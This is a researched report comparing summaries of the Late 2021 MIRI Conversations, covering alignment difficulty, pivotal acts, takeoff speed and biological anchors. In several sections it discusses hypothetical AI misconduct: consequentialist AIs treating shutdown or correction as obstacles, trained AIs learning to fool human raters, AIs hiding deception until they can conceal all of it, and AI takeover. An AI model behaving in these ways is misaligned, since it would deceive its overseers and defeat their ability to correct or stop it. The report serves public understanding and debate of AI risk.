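# Summaries and digests of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

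## The conversations and the summaries made of them

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chatroom debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them between 5 September and 27 November 2021 and published the transcripts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, took part in every one. He thought humanity was on course to die soon after somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. Most of the people he argued with thought humanity's odds were better.

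His main opponents were Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the series came out. The series page on the Effective Altruism Forum also lists Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and largely shared Yudkowsky's view, moderated the sessions with Ngo.

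The series has twelve logs, each a published transcript with its attached documents and comments. The last appeared on 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Two days later, several of the debaters took questions from the public on the forum LessWrong. The announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, says one purpose of the session was to help people digest the logs.

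The conversations needed summaries because they are long and MIRI chose to edit them very little. A plain-text copy of the first log, including comments, runs to about 180,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words. According to *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, edited and posted the series, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, and moved some messages so that answers sit nearer to their questions. They cut nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to appear.

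The series contains the chat as it happened, summaries that the debaters wrote for each other in shared documents, comments on those summaries, and afterthoughts from weeks later, with a colour key to tell them apart. The first log opens with remarks that Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November, then goes back to 5 September. Ngo states his own position most fully in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the ninth in the series, which is a shared document with other people's comments included. He explains there that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views" and now wanted to set out some positive beliefs.

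Yudkowsky admits in his November remarks that the two men also began at cross purposes, because he had come with guesses about where Ngo was likely to be stuck, while Ngo had come with questions. When Ngo first asked what kinds of AI he had in mind, Yudkowsky began by explaining that he tends to look for the step in the other person's plan that is secretly hard. Ngo replied that he had no particular plan. Yudkowsky later conceded that such responses make him look evasive in writing, but said that many of the answers come later in the conversation.

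### What they argued about

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and the first dispute was over how hard that is. Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and that someone careless would then run one at a strength that kills everyone. He therefore thought one of the first groups would have to carry out a pivotal act, his term for using an AI to prevent any later AI from destroying the world. He argued that an AI strong enough for that must be good at what he calls consequentialism (not the ethical theory), which means searching through possible courses of events and choosing plans by their results. A traveller whose train breaks down on the way to the airport does this by comparing buses, taxis and a lift from a neighbour, and taking whichever will get there in time for the flight. Yudkowsky worried that the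 same skill works equally well for any goal, including goals that people stand in the way of. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very difficult, but doubted that anyone has to start with such AIs. He suggested that an AI might understand mathematics or science better than any person while having little tendency to pursue goals in the world, and that it could then help with alignment research. Yudkowsky granted that a superhuman theorem prover might be built that way, but he knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems, and he thought that asking an AI to "solve alignment for us" would be far more dangerous. Ngo called this a crux, meaning a point on which changing your mind would also change your view of the larger question.

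The second dispute was about takeoff speed, or how suddenly AI goes from useful to overwhelming. Christiano defended gradualism, or soft takeoff, the view that AI's impact will grow continuously, with weaker versions of each powerful system arriving first. Phone cameras developed this way, improving a little each year until many people stopped buying any other kind. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano made the idea testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which AI passes quickly from modest impact to world-changing power. He compared this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing if each releases 1.001, so a tiny change in the input makes an enormous difference to the output. Christiano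 replied that if prototypes really jump from worthless to world-changing, some ordinary products should make such jumps too, and he offered to bet. They had trouble finding a bet because one on the end of the world would be hard to collect, and Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep most of AI's value out of the economic figures until then.

### MIRI's index page

In this report, a digest is any shorter text made from the logs to convey the arguments. MIRI made one itself, an index page with a few bullets under each log. Many of the bullets only name topics. The entry for Shulman's conversation, for instance, mentions trend lines, scaling laws and economic impact, but not what Shulman thinks about any of them. Other bullets condense an argument, and the longest passage on the page is a quotation from Soares.

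The laser analogy comes from notes that Soares wrote on 12 September, after the second session, because he suspected that Ngo had not understood some of Yudkowsky's points. He compares a plan to a beam of light. The steps of a poor plan work against each other. For example, it trades five oranges for two apples, and later trades the two apples for four oranges. In a plan good enough to steer history, the steps line up as light does in a laser. Such a plan also has to stay on target when things go wrong, like a laser that can refocus in fog and redirect itself when it hits a mirror. If people try to shut the AI down or point it at a different goal, their interference is one more obstacle for the plan to get past, like the fog or the mirror. The designers are asking for a beam that gets past every obstacle except the ones they put there themselves, which Soares calls "a very unnatural sort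 of object".

This analogy is the best thing on the page. It shows in a few lines why corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, might conflict with competence instead of coming with it. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", then added that he already knew why the point was true. His approval is good evidence that the analogy is faithful to his view, but weaker evidence that it would persuade anyone who doubted him.

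MIRI made a minor cut to the quotation, replacing Soares's apology for straining the comparison with an ellipsis. Later in the same notes, Soares guessed at Ngo's reply. He thought Ngo might accept everything about lasers and conclude that people had better save the world without one. Recent systems seemed to give Ngo grounds for hope, since AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the GPT language models had all achieved a lot with what Soares called shallow patterns. Soares himself expected the shallow kind of AI to be too weak either to save the world or to destroy it, and he thought this difference was close to the center of the disagreement.

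The index includes none of that. Its three bullets on the first log cover the topic of pivotal acts, Yudkowsky's argument about them, and the laser. Ngo's scepticism appears in one line under the second log, and his positive case appears only under the ninth. This is partly because Ngo mostly asked questions in the conversation, but the index could have included his reply, which is in the same document as the laser.

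The bullet on Christiano has a different problem. MIRI describes his soft takeoff view as the claim that "we already essentially have AGI tech", for example GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), and that people only need to scale it up steadily with more computing power over the coming decades, while its impact grows gradually and predictably. The part about gradual growth is fair, since Christiano did write that models improve continuously as people scale them up, and that AI would become more useful by small steps in one field after another.

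The rest doesn't match the log well. Christiano did remark in his 2018 essay that people could already build AIs able to go on learning indefinitely, only very slow ones, but he wrote this two years before GPT-3 and said that his case did not rest on it. When Yudkowsky brought up "AGI tech" in the chat, Christiano asked what that was. He forecasts smooth progress mainly because of money and competition. He expects that once companies are spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI, they will already have taken the easy gains, so any one group will find it hard to leap ahead. As for decades, he talks in the log about the next ten years, and only Yudkowsky mentions 2055.

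MIRI's bullet also makes the future Christiano predicted sound calmer than it was, so a reader who knew him only from that sentence could mistake a burst of rapid progress for evidence against him. He described AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, compared with the usual 3 or 4%. He even expected a hard takeoff if people held back from using AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

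MIRI was a party to this debate as well as its host. Yudkowsky and Soares argued its side, and Bensinger, the editor, made an argument of his own in one of the later logs. The index leans toward MIRI in its entry on the first log, but other entries lean the opposite way. In October Yudkowsky had written a fictional dialogue against "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting AGI by comparison with the computing done by brains and evolution. The index gives the dialogue one line, but it includes three arguments from a reply by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Haste would explain the sentence about Christiano about as well as bias would. Either way, the index is more useful for choosing which logs to read than for replacing them.

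### Other versions

Several people have also made audio versions of the logs. MIRI's index links to audio for most of them, and *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Barnett, 2025) offers a newer set of AI-generated recordings from September 2025, which Barnett made because he liked listening and found no good audio versions. None of these recordings condense the conversations, so they are not digests.

The first digests are in the logs themselves, where Ngo summarised each session within days and Yudkowsky corrected him line by line. Yudkowsky later asked all summarisers to stop saying what his "main" idea was. Shah covered both disputes in his Alignment Newsletter (2022), which links to other people's summaries of the Ngo debate, "with different emphases". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote essays for a general audience, and MIRI recommended the one on the biological anchors dispute in its newsletter.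 A competition in Berkeley produced another digest, and Issa Rice keeps notes on the page *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* of his personal wiki, Issawiki. The table lists the digests that readers are most likely to find, except the competition entry.

| Date | Author | Logs covered | Form | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ngo, with Yudkowsky's corrections | The first log, session by session | Paraphrased dialogue in a shared document | The debaters themselves |
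| September 2021 | Soares | The first log | Notes restating Yudkowsky's argument, with the laser analogy | Ngo and Yudkowsky |
| January 2022 | Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter | The first log and the "Takeoff Speeds" log | Numbered claims, followed by Shah's opinion | People who follow alignment research |
| From January 2022 | Alexander | The Ngo and Christiano debates, and the biological anchors dialogue | Essays | General readers |
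| 2022 | MIRI | The whole series | A few bullets per log | People deciding which log to read |
| Undated | Rice, on Issawiki | Selected logs | A table of summaries and personal reactions | Rice, and visitors to the wiki |

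## Rohin Shah's newsletter summary and the debaters' corrections

Three days after the first session, Ngo shared the first of his running summaries, written as a dialogue with speaker labels such as "Eliezer, summarized by Richard". Yudkowsky commented in the margins and Ngo revised, so their log includes both the summary's wording and the objections to it.

Ngo revised one sentence twice. He first wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, humanity's alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this was "declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky objected that "will" still made it an unconditional prediction. He thought people were more than an order of magnitude away from surviving if they carried on as they were, but that they could do something else. Ngo offered to add "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted.

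Soares tried to settle this recurring disagreement in the notes that contain his laser analogy. He suggested that Ngo say explicitly that Yudkowsky thinks almost any safety property is possible to build, but not by default and probably not in the time available. In return, Yudkowsky could acknowledge that "you can't" is a reasonable shorthand for this in a summary. That seems fair, though Soares added that the difference between the shorthand and the full claim matters a lot to anyone who accepts the rest of the argument.

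Shah was writing for people who had not taken part in the discussions. On 6 November 2021 he emailed a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo, asking them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, and both replied within three hours. Their emails open the last log of the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). The finished summary appeared in issue 171 of the newsletter, *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), in January 2022.

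### The argument as Shah published it

Shah (2022) gives Yudkowsky's side in four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either someone careless destroys the world, or someone else carries out a pivotal act first.
2. Both outcomes require plans with an enormous effect on the world. The simplest way to get such plans is consequentialist reasoning. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how Shah describes the deep learning of the time, probably won't be enough.
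3. Developers select AIs for doing impressive things, so they will eventually get AIs that reason this way. The selection does not constrain the goals that the plans serve, and most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power. People should therefore expect a catastrophe by default.
4. None of the methods that people have suggested seems to avert this.

Ngo replies that people might save the world with AIs that lack the intelligence and agency to destroy it, for example by having them do better alignment research. Yudkowsky answers that an AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already. Ngo also suggests an AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky responds that the risk is in the plan, which can still kill everyone if the AI made it for the wrong goal and people follow it without understanding it.

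Ngo also suggests constraining an AI's consequentialist reasoning, and building AIs that aim mainly at plans with certain properties, such as deference to a user. Yudkowsky grants that both are possible, but he expects them to weaken the reasoning and doubts that the first AGI will look like that.

Shah's summary gives no answer to Ngo's fifth reply, that people might coordinate to avoid using the riskiest systems, and explains in a parenthesis that the debate did not discuss it much. But Ngo did give two examples in the log. One was to monitor AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing a secret race. The other was to find arguments or demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky said the first was politically unrealistic and the second would take superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst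 skill to try to align.

Arguments about the difficulty of coordinating mattered more than their place in Shah's summary suggests. Ngo wrote on 12 November that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of these arguments. He was describing the whole debate, which continued after the sessions that Shah summarised.

### What the corrections changed

| Draft, November 2021 | Final, January 2022 | Who objected | Did the meaning change? |
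|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | His "argument in this dialogue" | Yudkowsky | Yes. Shah no longer implies that Yudkowsky's pessimism rests mainly on this |
| Catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" | Catastrophe "by default" | Yudkowsky | Somewhat. The draft allowed for only one kind of solution |
| "Narrow AI systems" | Systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" | Ngo | Yes. The new phrase also covers general AIs that are too weak or too passive to be a threat |
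| Narrow AI "could save the world but can't destroy it" | Cut | Ngo | Yes. Ngo thought plenty of people would use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world |
| AI doing better alignment research is "plausible, but seems unlikely" | AI that helps enough is "almost certainly already dangerous" | Yudkowsky | Yes, a great deal |

The last change replaces one of Yudkowsky's arguments. In the draft, he doubts that a collection of shallow heuristics will ever get good enough to do alignment research better than people. In the final text, he argues that any AI able to do research that powerful is dangerous, however it works. He compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

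Shah explained that he took the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called something like Ngo's proposal one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". But in the log, that remark is about an AI that designs tiny machines and never learns enough to notice the humans around it. Yudkowsky had said in the first session that solving alignment would be more dangerous than designing such machines, because it means writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. Shah had applied a small concession to a harder task, and he probably would not have found out if he hadn't sent the draft.

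When Yudkowsky objected to the phrase about finding a way to constrain the goals, Shah asked whether he should also change the earlier statement that selection "does not constrain the goals towards which those plans are aimed". He thought something like it was crucial to the argument and asked what should replace it. The log contains no reply, and Shah kept the sentence.

It covers the step that Shah found hardest to accept. On 14 November he complained in the Shah and Yudkowsky log that he kept asking why an AI would have a bad goal, and kept hearing what an AI would do if it had one. Yudkowsky returned to the question on 21 February 2022, a month after the newsletter came out. He argued that training gives an AI goals that happen to match the training measure under training conditions, and that the match fails when a more capable AI meets new conditions. Evolution selected humans for passing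 on their genes, for instance, but they built Moon rockets with little thought for how many descendants this would bring them. He added that human ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn that fooling the raters works. On this account training constrains an AI's goals a good deal, but to the wrong ones, whereas the sentence that Shah kept suggests that training leaves those goals open.

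The published answer about risky plans has a smaller flaw. Its opening, "It is the plan itself that is risky", could be read to mean that any plan powerful enough to matter is dangerous, whoever writes it. The answer does include the condition that the goal is wrong, but Shah had first understood Yudkowsky in this mistaken way, and the reading is encouraged by Soares's notes, where he calls such a plan scary "regardless of its source". Shah asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were smarter, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation that left the aliens able to correct it. Both said they could but wouldn't want to. Shah then saw that the danger depends on what the planner wants, and that reading the plan first is little protection, because a hostile superintelligence would choose one that looks good to its readers.

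### Whether to call an argument "main"

Yudkowsky objected to the word "main" so often that he put a request about it at the top of the first log. He asked summarisers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and listed similar substitutions. He explained that his arguments respond to the doubts of the person he is talking to. Years earlier, people had doubted that superintelligence was possible, so he argued about that. Ngo doubted the point about consequentialism, so they spent hours on it. A summariser can observe what Yudkowsky replied but has to guess which idea he considers his main one.

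He also suspected a less innocent cause. He told Ngo that describing someone as highly valuing an odd concept makes them look obsessed, and lets you avoid the thought that they are explaining it only because you got stuck. Ngo reasonably replied that he had stressed one thought experiment because Yudkowsky said a similar story had made the whole subject click for him.

Shah agreed to drop the word but asked what he should tell his readers. He said this might be one of several independent arguments for doom, in which case refuting it would change almost nothing. It might instead be the central argument, with emphases chosen for Ngo, in which case refuting it would change a lot. Or it might be something Yudkowsky rarely thinks about. The log contains no answer to this either.

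Yudkowsky was right about the wording, and a summariser loses nothing by adopting his substitutions. But Shah asked a different and better question, about how much of Yudkowsky's view depends on the points about consequentialism. Soares had written in September that these points seem to Yudkowsky "more like obvious background facts", which shows how interesting he finds them but not how much depends on them. An idea can seem too obvious to discuss and still support the rest of someone's view, and only Yudkowsky could have said whether these points did. "His argument in this dialogue" is accurate, but it doesn't tell newsletter readers whether a good rebuttal should reassure them.

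### Could safe AI help with alignment?

Shah gives his own opinion after the summary. He agrees that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that people will build AIs capable of it. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thinks that partial measures may keep AI safe up to the level needed for a pivotal act, that AIs may turn out to have good enough goals without much effort, and that people will coordinate somewhat. He wishes the debaters had said more about whether "non-scary AI" could do better alignment research, which "seems like a major crux".

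Yudkowsky asked in chat, on the day he received the draft, what such help would look like concretely. Shah suggested an AI assistant that inspects another network and labels its parts in understandable words or pictures. It might then rewrite the whole network as readable code. Another assistant could search for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that its developers can train the behaviour away.

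Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean three things. The first is help with literature reviews, which he considered safe but far too weak. The second is a superintelligence handing over a textbook from the future, which he considered strong enough but lethal. The third is clever training tricks that make networks easier to read, as in Shah's examples. He said the third had always been the plan, but he did not expect it to be enough, because better tools would show people more clearly that their AI was planning to kill them without giving them a way to stop it.

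Within hours of sending the draft, Shah said in chat that he meant the training tricks, and then that this was "not in fact the crux of disagreement". The next day he named the difficulty of alignment as the crux instead. Soares was not convinced, and wanted Shah to show first that he understood which problems Yudkowsky thought such tools would leave unsolved. The January newsletter still has the sentence about a major crux, with only "narrow" changed to "non-scary", even though Shah had dropped that claim, at least for the kind of help he had in mind.

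Scott Alexander later asked much the same question in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, framing it as which kind of AI comes first. One reason he gives for optimism is that a dangerous AI would have to work in secret, while people would give helpful AIs all the computing power, data and cooperation they could.

Yudkowsky had said that alignment research is so dangerous to hand over to AI partly because it involves writing AI code. AI assistants now write such code every day and no AI has taken over, which supports Shah and Ngo's view of the order of events. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about AI strong enough to make a decisive difference, and ordinary coding help may fall as far short of that as a literature review does.

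### The question about mathematics

Shah leaves out an exchange that has since become more interesting. In the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that "make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all". Yudkowsky answered that it rules out "very very little". He thought everyone would die because people would have to get certain dangerous things right on the first try, before easier technologies killed them.

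Yudkowsky then imagined aliens who promise a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He said people might survive by building a shallow mind that learns a vast number of proof patterns by playing against itself and searches very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do, but he wasn't sure this would work. Ngo meant an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky was warier of that because he thought the thinking people use to prove theorems is closely related to the thinking they use to make tools and manipulate each other.

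By 2026 AI had made dramatic progress in mathematics, and some of its proofs were machine-readable, as Yudkowsky's aliens require. He had allowed for this, but somebody who knew his view only from Shah's four steps might think the proofs refuted it.

We also learn little about alignment research from them. Yudkowsky pointed out that science, unlike theorem-proving, requires hypotheses about the real world, experiments to test them, and people who can judge the results. There is no program that can check a plan to make superintelligence safe the way a program can check a proof.

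His predictions about language models were riskier. On 13 November he predicted that large networks trained on online text would fail to learn engineering reasoning at the level of a smart human "before the world ends", and he imagined people tinkering with descendants of GPT-4 without getting them to design anything new. Language models have since become capable programmers, which counts against him to some extent, although he was thinking of physical machines, not software. He also said that small changes of architecture might void his prediction. Still, the designs that language models can produce are a much closer test of his view than the theorems are.

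### The takeoff debate as two lists

The other half of the newsletter's main feature covers the "Takeoff Speeds" log. Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were mostly talking past each other there, so he listed the ideas behind each view instead of following the conversation, and skipped their attempts to answer one another.

The list of arguments for sudden change begins with things that work only when all their parts are in place. Having 19 of 20 parts has little impact, and adding the last one brings the full impact at once. Smooth growth in an input can also produce a jump in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of its deception has no reason to try any, so its developers see no deception before it can hide all of it. New methods may look unimpressive as prototypes and then improve much faster than old ones. The step from chimpanzees to humans suggests that a small change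 in design can turn shallow thinking into something far more general. Finally, bureaucracy and regulation may keep useful AI out of the economy, so world output doesn't jump until an AI can ignore the rules.

The first argument for gradual change is that a measure tends to rise smoothly when many people work hard to improve it. You can forecast its progress from how much past effort achieved and how much effort people are making now. More effort also makes progress smoother, so Shah expected computer chips to improve more steadily than machine translation, and machine translation more steadily than coding assistants. Another argument is that crude versions of a technology come before good ones. His example is Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, which he expected to improve fairly smoothly as people put more work into it.

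Shah found the lists "quite compatible". He believed every item to some degree and wasn't sure either man would strongly reject any of them, though he supposed they must disagree about something they had not yet made explicit.

The lists are easier to follow than the log, and Shah is right that most of the items are compatible. For example, a nuclear pile can go critical in a world where chips improve smoothly. But one disagreement, about world output, was already explicit. The last item for sudden change is that world output probably won't show growth from AI before an AI can ignore the rules, while Christiano had forecast that output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Shah left that forecast off the gradual list. Including it would make the two lists contradict each other on something anyone can check in economic statistics.

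## Scott Alexander's essays for general readers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, retold the takeoff debate as an argument between two people, whereas Shah had broken it into two lists of ideas. Alexander quoted the debate at length and added jokes and examples of his own. This essay was the last of three he wrote in early 2022 about Yudkowsky's disagreements with other researchers. *Practically-a-book review* (2022), on the debate with Ngo, came out on 18 January, *Biological anchors* (2022) on 23 February, and the essay on Christiano on 4 April.

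### Tools and agents

In the Ngo essay, Alexander borrows a distinction from the researcher Eric Drexler. A tool AI does one specific thing, so even an infinitely strong chess engine could not drive a car, while an agent AI makes plans to achieve goals. Alexander tells readers that he is translating the debaters' own terms, "pattern-matching" and "consequentialism". Drexler's case for building only tools convinced Alexander when he first read it, but he writes that Yudkowsky "has unconvinced me".

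An exchange about planning changed his mind. Ngo imagined a system that produces plans only for hypothetical situations, and so never tries to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that this might be a little safer, but argued that the system becomes the dangerous planner if somebody describes the actual world to it as a hypothetical, even though nothing else about the system has changed.

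Alexander adds the example of GPT-∞, an imaginary language model that predicts text perfectly. Asking it to complete a paper that solves alignment sounds like a safe use of a tool, but it could also complete a story about what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our situation, so it must contain an accurate model of one. It would only need to connect that model to its output to become such an agent.

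The example makes Yudkowsky's point easy to see, but it doesn't show how likely the connection is. Alexander suggests that training might make the connection by accident if the agent earned more reward than the tool, which he says he is assuming. He also says he doesn't know whether the chance of a tool turning into an agent is 50% or 99%.

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography includes an abstract of Alexander's essay, with a note that an AI generated it. This digest of a digest gets the outline right, since Ngo hopes for tools and Yudkowsky doubts them. The details are worse:

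- In the abstract, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence is coming soon and could threaten humanity, and Ngo "counters". In the essay, both men accept this from the start.
- Yudkowsky's objection becomes that tools and agents blur together as AI gets more sophisticated. His actual point was that the planner already has the dangerous part, which is the planning.
- A phrase about "really effective minds that do stuff for us" appears as a quotation from Yudkowsky. It is a garbled version of Alexander's own words.
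- The conversation supposedly explores "the intricacies of human morality". The nearest thing in the essay is Alexander's aside about willpower, in which a heroin addict chooses between the drug and food for his child.

Alexander himself has disappeared from the abstract, and with him the news that the debate changed an informed reader's mind.

### Biological anchors

Cotra used her comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. She then forecast when the available computing, at the rate it was growing, would reach that amount. Astral Codex Ten reports that she found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner, partly because he thought new ideas would make the calculation irrelevant.

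Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently it is used, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra's model implied. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved far faster than she had assumed. Yudkowsky was therefore right that her dates were too late, but he has so far been wrong about the reason, because the AI of early 2026 still came from the approach that Cotra was measuring.

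### Christiano's forecast

The third essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, follows its sources least closely. Alexander warns that the debate is spread over several blog posts and chat logs, and that he will summarise it "as if it all happened at once".

Alexander begins with the forecast from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years, it would have doubled, and Christiano would be right as long as no one-year doubling had begun by then. He would be wrong if growth stayed near 3% until output doubled in a single year.

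Whether takeoff is slow or fast affects what people should do now. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level, and governments have time to react. In a fast one, any solution to alignment has to be ready before anyone can test it. Christiano was less certain of a slow takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. He told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

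In his log with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He did not deny that something underneath might be growing smoothly. Alexander explains this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. These are equal steps on the right graph, but nobody knows beforehand which graph that is.

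In comments on the debate, Matthew Barnett had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from perplexity when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trends a shell game. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and that if Yudkowsky disliked those measures, he should propose another. Christiano's demand is fair, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that the measure he cares about, the power to take over the world, has no past record to extrapolate from.

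### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the step to humans led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. That step took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls this comparison forced, but if AI went from chimpanzee to human level in a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling in between.

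Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple changes could still bring large gains in these abilities. But AI companies want useful products and will take every such gain as soon as they can, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily.

Alexander illustrates this with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have missed such an easy gain. Neither debater used this comparison, and it favours Christiano more than it should, because any executive knows that salespeople exist, while AI developers may want general intelligence just as badly and still not know what their systems lack.

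In the essay, Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless "because they're not general". Human brains, he says, evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He allows that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. Alexander reads this as a partial concession, and says Christiano persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee argument much weight.

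These passages appear in a different order in the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the 2018 essay section by section, pasting in extracts and typing his reactions. His remark about generality responds to a one-sentence summary. He pasted in the longer explanation about what evolution selects for only after making that remark. Alexander prints part of the explanation before the remark and omits Yudkowsky's separate reply to it.

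The essay leaves out Yudkowsky's best reply to the argument that persuaded Alexander, which is that evolution's aims don't matter here. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many at a time. If a few additions to a chimpanzee's brain opened up so many new abilities at once, then small changes can have enormous effects, and AI developers could find such a change too. The reply doesn't settle the matter, since developers might still find weaker but profitable kinds of generality first, and Yudkowsky granted that the training methods of the time slightly favored this outcome.

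### Self-improvement

Alexander builds the exchange about self-improvement from texts written in 2013, 2018 and 2021. It starts with Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", where he asks whether minds a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Alexander then writes "Paul answers" and quotes the 2018 essay, in which Christiano says AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Alexander has Yudkowsky respond "Oh, come on", which Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, more than three years after Christiano's essay.

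Yudkowsky's outburst also followed a one-sentence summary, but Alexander prints more of Christiano's section above it, including the statement that AI which helps to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth". Christiano denied only that the growth would start with a sudden break. The arrangement makes Yudkowsky appear to dismiss the longer argument, and hides how much the two men agreed on.

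Yudkowsky objected with a comparison to two nuclear piles, one in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and one in which each leads to 1.001. If both piles start with a million neutrons, the numbers are still close after 100 generations, at about 900,000 and 1.1 million. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has about 45 neutrons and the second has about 22 billion.

The arithmetic is right, but the speed depends on how long a generation lasts. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation takes 693 generations to double. Doubling therefore takes under 12 hours if each round of self-improvement lasts a minute, and about 58 years if each lasts a month. Yudkowsky expected the rounds to be short, but the neutron example is not evidence either way.

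Another of Alexander's objections to the comparison is that neutrons disappear, whereas an AI keeps the improvements it finds. He therefore thinks any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold. He prefers to imagine Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, spending a year on a discovery that raises his IQ by one point. The next discovery might take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is now smarter. An intelligence explosion happens if the second effect is stronger.

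This is a clearer way to put the question, but the threshold remains. Suppose each improvement makes another 0.5 improvements possible on average. One improvement then leads to about two in total, counting itself, before progress stops. If the average is 0.999, the total is about 1,000, and above 1 there is no limit. Nothing decays in this version, but the difference between just below 1 and just above it is still enormous. By writing "consistently", Alexander assumes that the AI is already above 1.

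He then imagines how the argument might continue. Christiano would say that AI takes over research gradually, so that people do less and less of the work for each breakthrough. Yudkowsky could answer that no AI can do two-thirds of the work without being able to do all of it, or that AI would pass through the intermediate stages within days. Alexander rejects both answers. He points out that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. Alexander is open about inventing these replies, but this means he decides the point against Yudkowsky partly by rejecting arguments he wrote for him.

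### What readers thought

Alexander declares the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave Christiano's output forecast a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate. He also cites a poll by Rafael Harth, in which readers placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky) before and after reading the debate. The median moved from 5 to 7.

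Alexander says the two results are similar, but they match only in direction. A median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale, so Harth's readers did not favour Christiano "absolutely" at all. There were only 35 of them, and the mean moved less, from 5.2 to 6.06. Metaculus has its own weakness, because a forecaster who expects AI to kill everyone can't earn points for being right.

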